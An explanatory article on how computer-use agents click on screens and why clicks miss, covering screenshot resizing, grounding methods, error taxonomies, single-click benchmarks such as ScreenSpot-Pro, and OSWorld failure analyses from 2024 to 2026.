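# The decline of grounding and misclick errors in computer-use agents

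## How a computer-use agent clicks, and how a click goes wrong

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates ordinary software by looking at the screen and issuing mouse and keyboard actions. These agents fill in web forms, edit spreadsheets, change system settings and move data between programs. The model is usually a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. A program called the harness supplies screenshots, defines which actions the model may request and carries them out on the machine.

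In 2024, researchers who examined failed runs most often recorded clicks in the wrong place. By 2026, other errors were more common in most such analyses. This change needs careful interpretation because a click can go wrong at several points between the screenshot and the button, and researchers have classified these errors differently.

### One step of the loop

The harness captures the screen, shrinks the image if it exceeds the model's size limit, and sends it to the model with the user's instruction and a record of earlier steps. The model outputs reasoning and then an action. One example in *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, is a left click 512 pixels from the left edge of the screenshot and 742 from the top. The harness performs the click and returns a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model outputs no further actions or the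 run reaches a step limit. The full record of a run, with its screenshots, reasoning and actions, is called a trajectory.

Many of the trajectories researchers have studied come from OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in web and desktop programs that Xie, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024. When a run ends, task-specific scripts check the machine's final state, such as the contents of a saved spreadsheet or the cookies left in a browser.

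Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, write a single step as

a_t ~ π(· | I, H_{t−1}, o_t)

where the model π produces the action a_t from the instruction I, the history H_{t−1} and the current screenshot o_t. The history holds every past action but only the last few screenshots, four for one of the models they tested and two for the other. An agent that overlooks a bad click therefore soon loses the picture that would have revealed it.

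The action typically has two parts, a stated intention ("Click on the Sales menu") and a mouse event with coordinates, and the two can disagree. In a case that Lee and colleagues describe, an agent output that intention with coordinates that fell on the neighbouring "Catalog" icon. A second model, which vetted actions before the harness ran them, relied on the wording and approved the click.

The agent may also get no sign that a click missed. Under Anthropic's protocol, the harness can return the same short text, such as "OK", whether the pointer hit the button or the blank space beside it. The model may also send several actions at once, such as a click on a search field followed by typing. If the click misses the field, the text goes to whichever control has keyboard focus, and the model sees no new screenshot until afterward. Anthropic warns that Claude "sometimes assumes outcomes of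 its actions" without checking, and suggests prompting it to take a screenshot after each step. OpenAI's current developer guide recommends returning a new screenshot after a short group of actions.

### What resizing does to a click

Models accept images only up to a certain size. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the limit for the Claude 4.6 models as 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 million pixels in total. A screen of 3840 by 2160 pixels has about 8.3 million, so the harness has to shrink the screenshot. Anthropic suggests 1280 by 720 as a safe starting point.

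A 24-pixel icon on that screen is only 8 pixels wide in the image the model receives, because the screenshot is reduced by a factor of 3840/1280 = 3. If the model aims at the icon's centre but is off by 5 pixels sideways, the error grows to 15 pixels when the harness multiplies the coordinates by 3 to return them to the real screen. The click misses because the icon's edge is only 12 pixels from its centre.

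If the model had made the same 5-pixel error on a full-size screenshot, it would have hit the target with 7 pixels to spare. This assumes that the model's aim, measured in pixels of the image it sees, is equally good at both sizes, but shrinking also destroys detail, which can make the aim worse. Anthropic gives the example of a 16-pixel checkbox, which shrinks to about 5 pixels, leaving less than 3 on either side of the centre.

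So a higher image limit can prevent misclicks even if the model's aim doesn't improve. Claude Opus 4.7 and later models accept images up to 2,576 pixels on the longer side. At that size the 24-pixel icon is about 16 pixels wide, and a 5-pixel error becomes only 7.5 pixels on the real screen, so the click still lands on the icon. An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Computer use* guide recommended sending screenshots at their original resolution, up to 10.24 million pixels, because this improves click accuracy. A 3840-by-2160 screenshot is within that limit and doesn't need to be shrunk. Some harnesses also let the model zoom in on part of the screen before it clicks.

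Sometimes the harness shrinks the screenshot but doesn't scale the coordinates back up. Suppose an icon at (3000, 1500) on the real screen appears at (1000, 500) in the smaller image. The model correctly outputs (1000, 500), but the harness clicks that point on the real screen, 2,000 pixels too far left and 1,000 too high. At this scale, a click meant for (x, y) lands at (x/3, y/3), so the error grows with distance from the top-left corner, and every click lands in the top-left ninth of the screen. On Apple computers, clicks can instead land too far right and too low, because a browser screenshot there often has twice the resolution of the system's mouse coordinates.

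Anthropic's troubleshooting advice sorts bad clicks by their pattern. A consistent offset in one direction points mainly to mismatched image dimensions. Clicks that land in roughly the right area but miss suggest a very small target or detail lost when the screenshot was shrunk. Clicks on the wrong element suggest an ambiguous instruction or several controls that look alike. The harness is largely responsible for the consistent offset, although in a trajectory it looks like very poor aim by the model. One cause of this offset is becoming less common. Anthropic's older interface silently shrank oversized screenshots, so the model and harness could be working from different images, but the current toolset rejects such images with an error.

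### Three ways of naming a target

Grounding means turning an intended target, such as "the Save button", into a place on the screen or an element to act on. Agents do this by giving raw coordinates, selecting an element from the accessibility tree, or choosing a numbered box on the screenshot, and the method determines which errors are possible.

A model that uses raw coordinates writes the position as text, for example "x=0.125, y=0.23", the same way it writes sentences. *GUI-Actor* (2025) lists three difficulties with this. First, nothing in the design ties the digits to the spot they describe, so the model has to learn the connection from a great deal of data. Second, training usually rewards one exact point, although any point inside a button would work. Third, the vision component processes the image in coarse patches, from which the model has to infer a precise position. For scale,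 Anthropic measures images in blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, and the 8-pixel icon from the example above would cover about 8% of one block. Some systems use a fixed grid instead of pixels. The grid in Lee and colleagues' experiments has 1,000 steps in each direction, so one horizontal step covers almost 4 pixels on a screen 3,840 pixels wide.

In this scheme the agent can choose any point on the screen, so it can make every kind of bad click. It can narrowly miss a control and click empty space, hit a neighbouring control, or shift every click by the same amount. But the scheme also works on any software that draws to the screen, and it lets the agent perform actions such as dragging to an exact spot in a picture.

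The accessibility tree is the structured list of on-screen elements that software exposes to tools such as screen readers. In OSWorld the raw tree ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so Xie and colleagues filtered it down to each element's type, name, text, position and size. The model still had to output coordinates, but it could work them out from the list instead of estimating them from an image. OpenAI's current browser tools don't use coordinates. The harness returns each control with a reference, a role and a label, such as a button labelled "Create badge" with the reference "save", and the model specifies "save" as the control to click.

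The model then can't narrowly miss a control, but it can still choose the wrong entry, and two entries may have the same label. It also can't click a control that the software never listed. Missing controls are a common complaint. *GUI-Actor* calls such data "often noisy, inconsistent, or unavailable across platforms", and Xie and colleagues note that not all software supports it well.

Set-of-Mark prompting lets a model choose part of a picture by number. In *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used image-segmentation software to divide a picture into regions and printed a number on each. Software then looks up the region for the number the model gives. A number at the centre of a large object may cover a smaller one, so their procedure handles the smallest regions first, excludes the area those cover from the larger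 ones, and puts each number at the point farthest from its region's boundary.

The method replaces coordinate errors with labelling errors. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) reports two kinds with GPT-4V, an early OpenAI vision model. The model sometimes made up a number when it should have indicated that the right element had no box. On crowded pages, it often gave the number of an adjacent element. The marking software also makes errors. *GPT-4V in Wonderland* (2023) describes correct choices that automatic scoring counted as wrong because the software had cut one control into several regions.

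None of the three inputs was best for every model in OSWorld's first tests. GPT-4V completed 5.26% of tasks from screenshots alone, 12.17% with the accessibility tree added and 11.77% with numbered boxes. Google's Gemini-ProV did best from screenshots alone, completing 5.80% of tasks, compared with 3.48% with the tree and 1.06% with the boxes. Xie and colleagues suspected that the boxes became clutter on desktop screens, because these have high resolution and can show hundreds of spreadsheet cells. They also noted that some operations need a precise position that a box can't express.

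### Kinds of error

Suppose the task is to export an open report as a PDF, and the File menu offers "Print", "Export" and "Save a Copy".

- Misclick, or coordinate error: the agent means the right control, but the click lands somewhere else. It intends "Export" and hits "Print", one line away.
- Wrong-element choice: the click lands where the agent meant it to, but that control is the wrong one for the task. The agent aims at "Save a Copy", hits it squarely and gets another editable document.
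- Perception error: the agent misreads, misses or invents something on the screen. The export window is set to PNG, and the agent takes this for PDF and leaves it alone.
- Planning error: the agent pursues a wrong goal, breaks a constraint of the task or follows an unworkable procedure. The user asked for page 3 only, and the agent sets out to export the whole report.
- Failure to notice the result: a warning that the file already exists has blocked the export, and the agent announces that it has finished.

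Psychologists who study human error distinguish slips, where the intention is right but the execution goes wrong, from mistakes, where the intention itself is wrong. A misclick is a slip, while choosing the wrong element or making a planning error is a mistake.

Published labels often blur that distinction. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CUADebug*, use a single code for targeting the wrong coordinates or the wrong element, as does the grounding label in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). *Fara-1.5* (2026) is stricter, using its grounding error label only when the agent identified the correct target but the coordinates missed it. It has a separate label for targets that do not exist on the current screenshot. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, sort failures into four broad groups: reasoning and planning, action, perception, and memory.

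A total under one of the merged labels is therefore an upper limit on misclicks, but only a rough one, because some misclicks may be counted under other labels. Zhang and colleagues also have codes for an action that contradicts the agent's stated plan and for an action of the right type with wrong parameters, which include coordinates. Lee and colleagues separate a near miss on the right control from an accurate click on a wrongly chosen one, but they filed the click that was meant for "Sales" and landed on "Catalog" under a third label, a mismatch between the stated intention and the action.

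Runs often contain more than one error. The root cause is the earliest uncorrected error that made the run fail. Zhang and colleagues' annotators find it by working backwards from the final failure to the first step that introduced a new causal error. In one case, an agent had to make a line chart in a spreadsheet. It took the chart type "Points and Lines" to be already selected when "Points Only" was highlighted, and continued through the remaining dialogs to a chart without lines. The annotators recorded a perception error at step 21 and did not count the agent's later acceptance of a visibly wrong chart. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* applies the same earliest-failure rule, while Sun and colleagues let annotators tag a failed run with every error that helped cause it, so their percentages can add up to more than 100.

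### Failure share and error rate

Researchers report errors in two ways. A failure share is the fraction of failed runs attributed to one kind of error. An error rate is the fraction of all attempts, such as clicks, that go wrong in a given way.

Suppose an agent makes 2,000 clicks in 100 runs and misses 60 times, an error rate of 3%. It notices most of the misses and clicks again. Forty runs fail, 20 of them because of a misclick, so misclicks have a failure share of 50%. If the same agent gets tasks that need more planning but the same clicking, its error rate stays at 3% and misclicks still cause 20 failures, but bad plans cause another 60, so the failure share of misclicks drops to 25%. If the agent instead improves equally at everything on the original tasks, so that only 10 runs fail, 5 of them because of misclicks, the share is still 50%, although misclicks cause only a quarter as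 many failures.

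## Tests of a single click

The simplest way to measure how often a model misclicks is to test a single click apart from the rest of the task. The model receives one screenshot and one instruction, such as "delete file or folder", and answers with one point. An annotator has drawn a box around the control that carries out the instruction, and the answer counts as correct if the point lies inside the box.

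The score on such a test is the click accuracy, which Li, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Auxiliary Reasoning Unleashes GUI Grounding in VLMs*, write as

Acc = (1/N) · Σ_{i=1}^{N} 1[(x_i, y_i) ∈ B_i]

Here N is the number of test items, (x_i, y_i) is the point the model gives for item i, and B_i is the box for that item. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the point is inside the box and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives the fraction of points that land inside their boxes. A model that hits 1,200 of 1,272 boxes scores 94.3%. A point one pixel outside the box scores 0, the same as a point on the far side of the screen.

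### The benchmarks

ScreenSpot was released in 2024 with SeeClick, an early model trained specifically for grounding. ScreenSpot has 1,272 items covering phone, desktop and web screens. Some of the boxes were wrong and some instructions were ambiguous, so the OS-Atlas team, which had developed another grounding model, released a corrected version, ScreenSpot-v2, the same year. It has the same number of items. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correction re-annotated 11.3% of the samples.

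Both sets are fairly easy, partly because many of the screenshots show only a cropped part of a screen. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from full screens. It has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, from 23 professional applications such as Photoshop, AutoCAD, MATLAB and Excel, and from everyday operations in Windows, macOS and Linux. People with at least five years' experience of a program created the items during their usual work in it. They pressed a shortcut key to capture the screen, then marked a control and wrote the instruction on the spot. At least two annotators reviewed each item. The team favoured screens larger than 1920 by 1080 pixels, and screenshots from two-monitor setups show both monitors.

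The average target takes up 0.07% of the screenshot in ScreenSpot-Pro and 2.01% in ScreenSpot. On a screen of 3840 by 2160 pixels, those areas equal squares about 76 and 408 pixels wide. If a harness shrinks the screenshot to 1280 by 720, the smaller square is about 25 pixels wide in the image the model receives.

Two other test sets, OSWorld-G and UI-Vision, appear often in recent work. OSWorld-G has finely annotated targets and some items with no target, where the model should refuse. UI-Vision covers desktop software. *ConClick* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 510 OSWorld-G items that have a target and 5,479 UI-Vision items.

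### Scores since 2024

On the original ScreenSpot, SeeClick scored 53.4% in 2024 and ByteDance's UI-TARS-7B scored 89.5% in 2025. ("7B" means about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards.) *Seg2Click* (Wang and Huang, October 2026) reported 92.1% for a 9B model. Scores are even higher on ScreenSpot-v2, where the best model that Yuan and colleagues tested, UI-Venus-1.5-8B, reached 96.3%.

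ScreenSpot-Pro has distinguished between models for longer. OS-Atlas-7B led the first results with 18.9%, while GPT-4o, then a leading general model from OpenAI, scored 0.8%. In May 2026, *GUI-C²* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reported 46.4% for a small model, and the Seg2Click model reached 55.2% in October. General frontier models had overtaken both by then. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* listed a score of 92.7% for that model, in a row labelled "no tools".

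| Reported | Model | Help at test time | Text | Icons | Overall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | GPT-4o | none | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | *ScreenSpot-Pro* |
| 2025 | OS-Atlas-7B | none | 28.1% | 4.0% | 18.9% | *ScreenSpot-Pro* |
| 2025 | OS-Atlas-7B | second look at a crop | 55.7% | 15.1% | 40.2% | *ScreenSpot-Pro* |
| May 2026 | GUI-C²-3B | crops around small targets | 61.6% | 21.7% | 46.4% | *GUI-C²* |
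| October 2026 | Seg2Click-9B | none | 68.9% | 33.1% | 55.2% | *Seg2Click* |
| October 2026 | ConClick-8B | none | – | – | 66.0% | *ConClick* |
| October 2026 | ConClick-8B | second look at crops | – | – | 72.4% | *ConClick* |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | no tools | – | – | 76.9% | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | no tools | – | – | 87.3% | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | no tools | – | – | 92.7% | OpenAI |

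In less than two years, OpenAI's general models went from missing almost every target on this test to missing about one in fourteen. Each figure for its own models is the best result across all reasoning-effort settings. Neither these figures nor the ConClick results include separate scores for text and icons.

Icons are much harder to click correctly than text targets where the two are scored separately. In ScreenSpot-Pro, a target counts as an icon only if it has no text label. Icons make up 37% of the items but more than half of the Seg2Click model's misses. Li, Meng and colleagues suggest several reasons. Professional programs have too many functions to describe each one in words on the interface, and they assume that users already know the symbols. Many of these symbols also have specialised meanings that seldom appear in the web data most models learn from. A model may therefore miss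 an icon because it doesn't know what the icon means, rather than because it aims badly.

Help at test time can greatly change a model's score. OS-Atlas-7B more than doubled its accuracy, without further training, when it could look again at a crop around its first guess. Such differences also make scores from different sources hard to compare. LLM Stats' *ScreenSpot Pro* leaderboard lists the older GPT-5.2 at 86.3%, well above the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's table, so they were probably tested with different set-ups.

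A model's score also depends on the form in which it gives its answer. When Li, Shao and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for plain coordinates on ScreenSpot-v2, it hit 11.7% of the target boxes. It hit 95.2% when they printed a numbered grid on the screenshot and let it choose cells, first on the whole image and then on an enlarged crop. They saw a similar gap inside Gemma 3 12B, an open model whose attention (a measure of which parts of the input the model draws on) they could inspect. On the original ScreenSpot, the point of highest attention in one layer fell inside the target box for 29.0% of items, while the coordinates the model wrote did so for 9.6%.

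GPT-4o's 0.8% may therefore reflect its ability to write coordinates more than its ability to find a button. But for an agent that works with raw coordinates, learning to write them still improves its clicking, because it removes the errors that happen after the agent has identified the right control.

### Where the misses land

Click accuracy doesn't distinguish a near miss from a click on a different control. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues examined the wrong answers of ten models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five datasets, 161,640 predictions in all. They used OmniParser-v2, a program that detects interface elements in an image, to find out what each wrong point hit. A wrong point inside another element counts as a wrong-element prediction, and any other wrong point counts as background. They also recorded whether the point fell within a rectangle around the target, three times its width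 and height.

Between 74% and 88% of the misses in each dataset landed on another element, whereas the researchers calculated that random clicks would hit one only 23% to 39% of the time. For every model on every dataset, the largest group of misses landed on other elements outside the rectangle.

A click outside the rectangle can still be close to the target. For an icon 24 pixels wide, the rectangle is 72 pixels wide, so a click 40 pixels to one side of the icon's centre counts as far. Misses were also at least 2.7 times as dense inside the rectangle as outside it in every combination of model, dataset and rectangle size. The models tend to miss near the target, but most misses fall outside the rectangle because that area is so much larger.

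The table below shows the wrong-element rate on ScreenSpot-Pro by type of software, as a percentage of all predictions and rounded to whole numbers.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong element, overall | CAD | Development | Creative | Scientific | Office | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Actor-7B | 44 | 44 | 52 | 46 | 44 | 46 | 28 | 43 |
| SE-GUI-7B | 47 | 38 | 41 | 43 | 40 | 35 | 22 | 42 |
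| GUI-G²-7B | 48 | 33 | 38 | 38 | 36 | 31 | 20 | 32 |
| OpenCUA-7B | 49 | 35 | 40 | 41 | 42 | 30 | 22 | 29 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 50 | 33 | 33 | 40 | 37 | 33 | 20 | 31 |
| V2P-7B | 52 | 42 | 45 | 44 | 52 | 37 | 23 | 42 |
| GUI-Libra-8B | 55 | 38 | 44 | 43 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 38 |
| GTA1-7B | 55 | 35 | 45 | 38 | 38 | 39 | 18 | 29 |

Office programs have the lowest rate for every model. A more accurate model doesn't necessarily hit fewer wrong elements. GUI-Libra-8B is about five points more accurate than UI-TARS-1.5-7B, but it hits a wrong element about five points more often, because far fewer of its misses fall on the background.

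When a model clicks the wrong element, the predicted point alone doesn't show whether the model chose that element or misclicked while aiming for the right one. There is some evidence for wrong choices. On 55% to 79% of the items that at least two models missed, depending on the dataset, two or more models clicked the same wrong element. Random misclicks by different models would rarely land on the same element, although some could if it was right beside the target.

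The researchers then trained one of the ten models, Qwen3-VL-8B, to prefer the target over a tempting wrong element. They collected 4,292 examples in which two other models had both picked the same wrong element, and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary examples. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 54.7% to 66.0%, and to 72.4% when the trained model also re-examined enlarged crops.

| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | Accuracy | On another element | Elsewhere | Share of misses on another element |
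|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 54.7% | 33.8% | 11.5% | 75% |
| Trained on the same number of random examples | 59.9% | 32.6% | 7.5% | 81% |
| Trained on the selected examples, coordinates only | 62.4% | 32.3% | 5.3% | 86% |
| Full ConClick training | 66.0% | 30.3% | 3.7% | 89% |
| Full training and a second look at crops | 72.4% | 25.9% | 1.8% | 94% |

The method was aimed at clicks on wrong elements, but about two thirds of the gain from full training came from correcting misses that had landed elsewhere. Clicks that landed on no element almost disappeared, while clicks on the wrong element became only somewhat rarer. Training on random examples produced nearly half of the full gain. Part of that may come from a change of format, since the original model answered in pixels and the trained versions answered on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On OSWorld-G, however, most of the gain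 came from fewer wrong-element predictions.

The improvement also varied by type of software. In CAD programs, the wrong-element rate fell from 39.1% to 29.9% after full training and to 26.4% with the second look. In creative software, it was still 38.7% after full training and 31.4% with the second look.

These figures depend on the element detector. Two annotators checked 100 points that the automatic method had classed as clicks on the wrong thing and agreed with 92 of those classifications. The measurements also cover only small models. GPT-6 Astra misses far fewer targets, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't show where those misses land.

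### Clicks that work outside the box

A click on a control other than the benchmark's target can still do what the instruction asked. On a shopping page, for example, a product's picture and name often open the same page, but the benchmark's box covers only one of them. Yuan and colleagues therefore graded clicks by what they do.

The test used two working web applications, a code-sharing site called Gitea and an online shop built with Django Oscar. A program opened a page in a browser, clicked a point and recorded the result, such as a new page, a dialog, a visible change or nothing. It blocked any request that would have changed data on the server. A model's click counted as correct if its result matched the most common result of clicks inside the target's box.

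They tested three strong models of 7 or 8 billion parameters this way. On Gitea, 17.6% to 20.5% of the clicks that the box rule rejected had in fact worked, and in the shop 29.7% to 38.1% had. The models already hit most of the boxes, so crediting these clicks raised their accuracy by only about two points.

The original instructions identified each control by its text, so an instruction could fit several controls with the same text. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite the instructions as ordinary requests. With the new instructions, 14.3% of rejected clicks on Gitea and 34.8% of those in the shop worked.

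Most of the disagreement came from duplicate elements. In 193 Gitea items, the instruction matched several elements that all did the same thing. The models clicked the marked one 28.5% to 35.2% of the time but got the intended result at least 90.7% of the time. In another 301 items, the matching elements did different things, and the models were right only about a third of the time under either rule.

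ScreenSpot-v2 consists of still images, so the researchers could not try the clicks and instead judged 360 rejected ones by eye, without knowing which of 11 models had made them. They accepted 6.4% as equivalent to clicking the target. The rate was 14.4% for web pages but about 1% for phone and desktop screens, where a control usually has a single place to click. It was also higher for stronger models, at about a fifth for clicks from the three larger models and 2.9% for clicks that only 3B models had made.

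This correction matters most when two models are close. It adds 0.2 to 1.8 points to a model's ScreenSpot-v2 score, while the median gap between a new model and its strongest rival of the same size was 1.15 points across 58 published comparisons. The lead of UI-Venus-1.5-8B over GTA1-7B shrinks from 2.9 points to 1.7. Three pairs of models, each less than a point apart, swap places, although the estimates are too uncertain to show which model in each pair is better. Chance also affects these comparisons, since the same 3B model's ScreenSpot-v2 score varied by up to 2.6 points when the researchers trained it three times with different random seeds.

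None of this undermines the main trend on ScreenSpot-Pro, where the gains are tens of points and the tasks mostly use desktop software. It also has little effect on the ConClick result there. In a check of 500 wrong-element predictions from all five datasets, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash classified the marked target as the only element that fitted the instruction in 94% of cases.

Crediting clicks on equivalent controls made little difference in training. Reinforcement learning for grounding usually rewards a model for clicking inside the marked box, which penalises clicks on a working duplicate. Yuan and colleagues trained one version of a 3B model with that reward and another with a reward that also credited equivalent controls. The two versions' scores, averaged over three runs, differed by less than a quarter of a point on each of four test sets. On 96 new items with several equivalent elements,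 the model already got the intended result 92% of the time before training, and it did so every time after training with either reward.

### What one click leaves out

In a single-click test, the model is given a description of what to click, whereas in a real task the agent also has to decide what it needs, such as the File menu. A model with perfect click accuracy could still choose the wrong menu. Li, Meng and colleagues left planning and execution out of ScreenSpot-Pro because the licences of the professional programs made running full tasks legally risky.

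The instructions leave some interpretation to the model. To follow "delete file or folder", it has to identify the delete symbol and the open window the user has in mind. Low scores therefore reflect both poor aim and poor understanding, and a rise in click accuracy doesn't show which of the two improved.

The screen is also frozen, so no menu closes and no page is still loading, and the test ends after one answer. Click accuracy counts all misses equally. In a real run, a click on blank space often does no harm, and an agent that notices the miss can try again, but a click on the wrong control may open another window or do something irreversible. In an example from *ConClick*, an agent that should review an invoice clicks "Pay now" instead of "Review details".

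Click accuracy can't be converted into a rate of finished tasks. If every click had a 92.7% chance of success and no miss could be repaired, an agent could finish at most 22% of tasks that require 20 clicks. GPT-6 Astra nevertheless earned 72.6% of the available credit on OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks took it roughly 40 minutes each. Most buttons are easier to hit than the targets in ScreenSpot-Pro, and an agent can correct some of its misses during a task.

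## Failed runs examined in 2024 and 2025

Researchers have to examine failed runs to find out how often a misclick makes a whole task fail. OSWorld's 2024 error analysis is the starting point for comparisons with later agents.

### The 550 failures from OSWorld

Xie and colleagues sampled 550 failed runs by agents built on GPT-4V. More than 75% contained inaccurate mouse clicks, the most common error. The agents wrote their actions in Python, with comments explaining what they meant to do. The comments often set out a detailed and correct plan, but the coordinates in the code were wrong. Xie and colleagues took this to mean that the agents planned well but executed poorly.

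Inaccurate clicks led to two other frequent errors. One was repeated clicking, where the agent missed, adjusted its aim and missed again. The agents had only 15 steps per task, so a few rounds of this could use them all up. The other began when a stray click opened a pop-up or an unrelated program. The agents lacked knowledge of most professional software and often couldn't get back to where they had been. They also received only the three most recent screenshots and actions.

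Some of the failures had little to do with click accuracy. One agent, asked to reduce the brightness of a picture in the image editor GIMP, didn't know which menu to use and tried things at random until it ran out of steps. Another, asked to centre a document's title, selected irrelevant words and opened irrelevant menus. Xie and colleagues also mention misread instructions, overlooked details and web advertisements that distracted agents, but they give no counts.

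The 75% is the share of failed runs with at least one inaccurate click, whether or not that click caused the failure. A run would count even if the agent missed a button, recovered, and failed ten steps later because of a bad plan. A run could also contain several kinds of error, as the link between misclicks and repeated clicking implies. The 2026 studies that assign each failure a single root cause measure something narrower. Xie and colleagues do not say who labelled the runs, or whether an accurate click on a wrongly chosen control counted as inaccurate.

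They also used the word "grounding" broadly, to include mistakes that more accurate clicking would not have fixed. They attributed Claude 3 Opus's low scores to poor grounding. In one of their examples, it treated a double-click as a way to select a file rather than open it, and in another, it typed replacement text in a code editor without clicking the button that replaces every match.

The 550 runs came from "different settings", and the mix is unknown. A single pass through OSWorld's 369 tasks can't produce 550 failures, so the sample must cover at least two settings. The mix matters because the agents had to estimate coordinates from the image in only some settings.

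### What happened when agents didn't have to aim

Xie and colleagues tested most of their models with several kinds of input. Set-of-Mark was the only one that did not require the model to write coordinates. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed and includes the earlier GPT-4V and Gemini-ProV figures for comparison.

| Model | Screenshot | Screenshot and tree | Set-of-Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
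| GPT-4V | 5.26 | 12.17 | 11.77 |
| GPT-4o | 5.03 | 11.21 | 4.59 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.42 | 4.41 | 6.72 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.40 | 5.10 | 7.79 |
| Gemini-ProV | 5.80 | 3.48 | 1.06 |
| CogAgent | 1.11 | 1.32 | 0.99 |

With the tree added, GPT-4V and GPT-4o completed more than twice as many tasks. GPT-4, working from the tree alone, completed 12.24% of tasks, the best result in the study. These results fit the finding that the models were bad at working out positions from an image. Better aim may not explain the whole gain, however, because the tree also supplies the name, type and text of each element.

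Set-of-Mark gave mixed results. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did best with it, but GPT-4o did slightly worse than with plain screenshots.

Many of the runs with misclicks would probably have failed even with perfect aim. GPT-4V completed 11.77% of the tasks when it could choose numbered boxes instead of producing coordinates, compared with about 5% from screenshots. If a misclick had been the only problem in three quarters of its failures from screenshots, perfect aim would have raised its success rate to 76%, above the 72% that human testers achieved. The boxes caused some failures of their own, but these probably don't account for the whole gap.

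The tree's effect also depended on the type of task. In everyday programs (a browser, a media player and an email client), it raised GPT-4V's success rate from 7.58% to 24.50%. On tasks that spanned several programs, the tree lowered the rate from 6.04% to 4.64%, and numbered boxes raised it from 6.04% to only 6.57%.

Two smaller tests support the same conclusion. In the first, Xie and colleagues shrank the screenshots for a tenth of the tasks. Agents that worked from plain screenshots did better at higher resolutions. They had to give coordinates for the full 1920-by-1080 screen even when the image was smaller, so some of their misses may have come from a failure to convert between the two scales. With Set-of-Mark, which required no conversion, success improved when the image shrank to 768 by 432 and dropped noticeably only at half that size. Agents could apparently still read the 768-by-432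 image well enough to choose a control.

The second test used 28 tasks on which the Set-of-Mark agent did fairly well, with a success rate of 50.79%. Before each run, the researchers moved the program's window, shrank it to its minimum size, or covered the screen with irrelevant programs. Performance dropped by 60% to 80%, which would leave a success rate of roughly 10% to 20%. The agents could sometimes switch between windows, but they failed to maximise the one they needed and got stuck on other things. They chose numbered boxes instead of estimating coordinates, so coordinate errors can't explain the drop. Some of the drop may be a selection effect, since tasks picked for their good results tend to go less well the next time.

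Structured input still had mixed effects in 2025. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026) ran Agent S2 on one task in each of nine applications, with and without the accessibility tree. The tree cut the number of steps from 49 to 17 in GIMP. In LibreOffice's word processor, spreadsheet and presentation programs, whose trees can contain thousands of entries, the agent used all 50 allowed steps with the tree, up from 21, 14 and 32. Numbered boxes then cut the word-processor task to 16 steps and the spreadsheet task to 10, but did not shorten the presentation task. With one task per application, these results show only that structured input can either reduce or increase the number of steps.

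### Repeated clicks in 2025

Agents improved quickly after OSWorld's release. Abhyankar and colleagues compared the published trajectories of 16 agents, the best of which had completed 41.4% of OSWorld's tasks. Many newer agents used a large model to plan and a small one to find coordinates. In GTA1, for example, OpenAI's o3 proposed several actions at each step, a second call to o3 picked one, and GTA1-7B, one of the grounding models from the single-click tests, turned it into a point on the screen.

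This design makes misclicks easier to recognise because the planned action and the coordinates come from different models. Abhyankar and colleagues ran GTA1 on 39 OSWorld tasks with a limit of 100 steps. In 23% of its failures, the agent repeated a step with a correct plan but wrong coordinates. In one run, the planner correctly called for a click on the blue "Open" button in the VS Code editor, but the grounding model couldn't hit it, and the task failed after 100 steps.

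The drop from OSWorld's 75% to 23% doesn't measure a decline in misclicks. If "failures" here means failed tasks, 23% is at most nine runs. Abhyankar and colleagues don't say who judged the plans correct, and they don't describe the labels as exclusive, so a run in this group may have had other faults too. The category also leaves out any misclick the agent didn't repeat.

The study also reports that loops caused by grounding errors wasted 66% of steps. That is a share of steps, not of failures, and it covers only failed tasks that ran for more than 50 steps. An automatic rule identified the loops. It compared each step with the next and looked for at least two of four similarities:

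- similar text from the planner
- similar wording of the action
- coordinates within 50 pixels of each other
- nearly identical screenshots

In one of the long runs, the agent had to make Bing the default search engine in Chrome. Ten loops took up 72 of its 100 steps. In the worst, the planner tried to scroll through a list in the settings, but the grounding model kept pointing at the row of browser tabs. That loop lasted 18 steps, took 27 minutes and cost $8.47. Across all the loops that Abhyankar and colleagues detected, the agent recovered in 54% of cases, abandoned its approach in 37% and hit the step limit in 9%.

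The effect was smaller across all 39 tasks. Counting the time spent on steps caused by grounding failures as grounding time raised grounding's share of the total from 2% to 12%.

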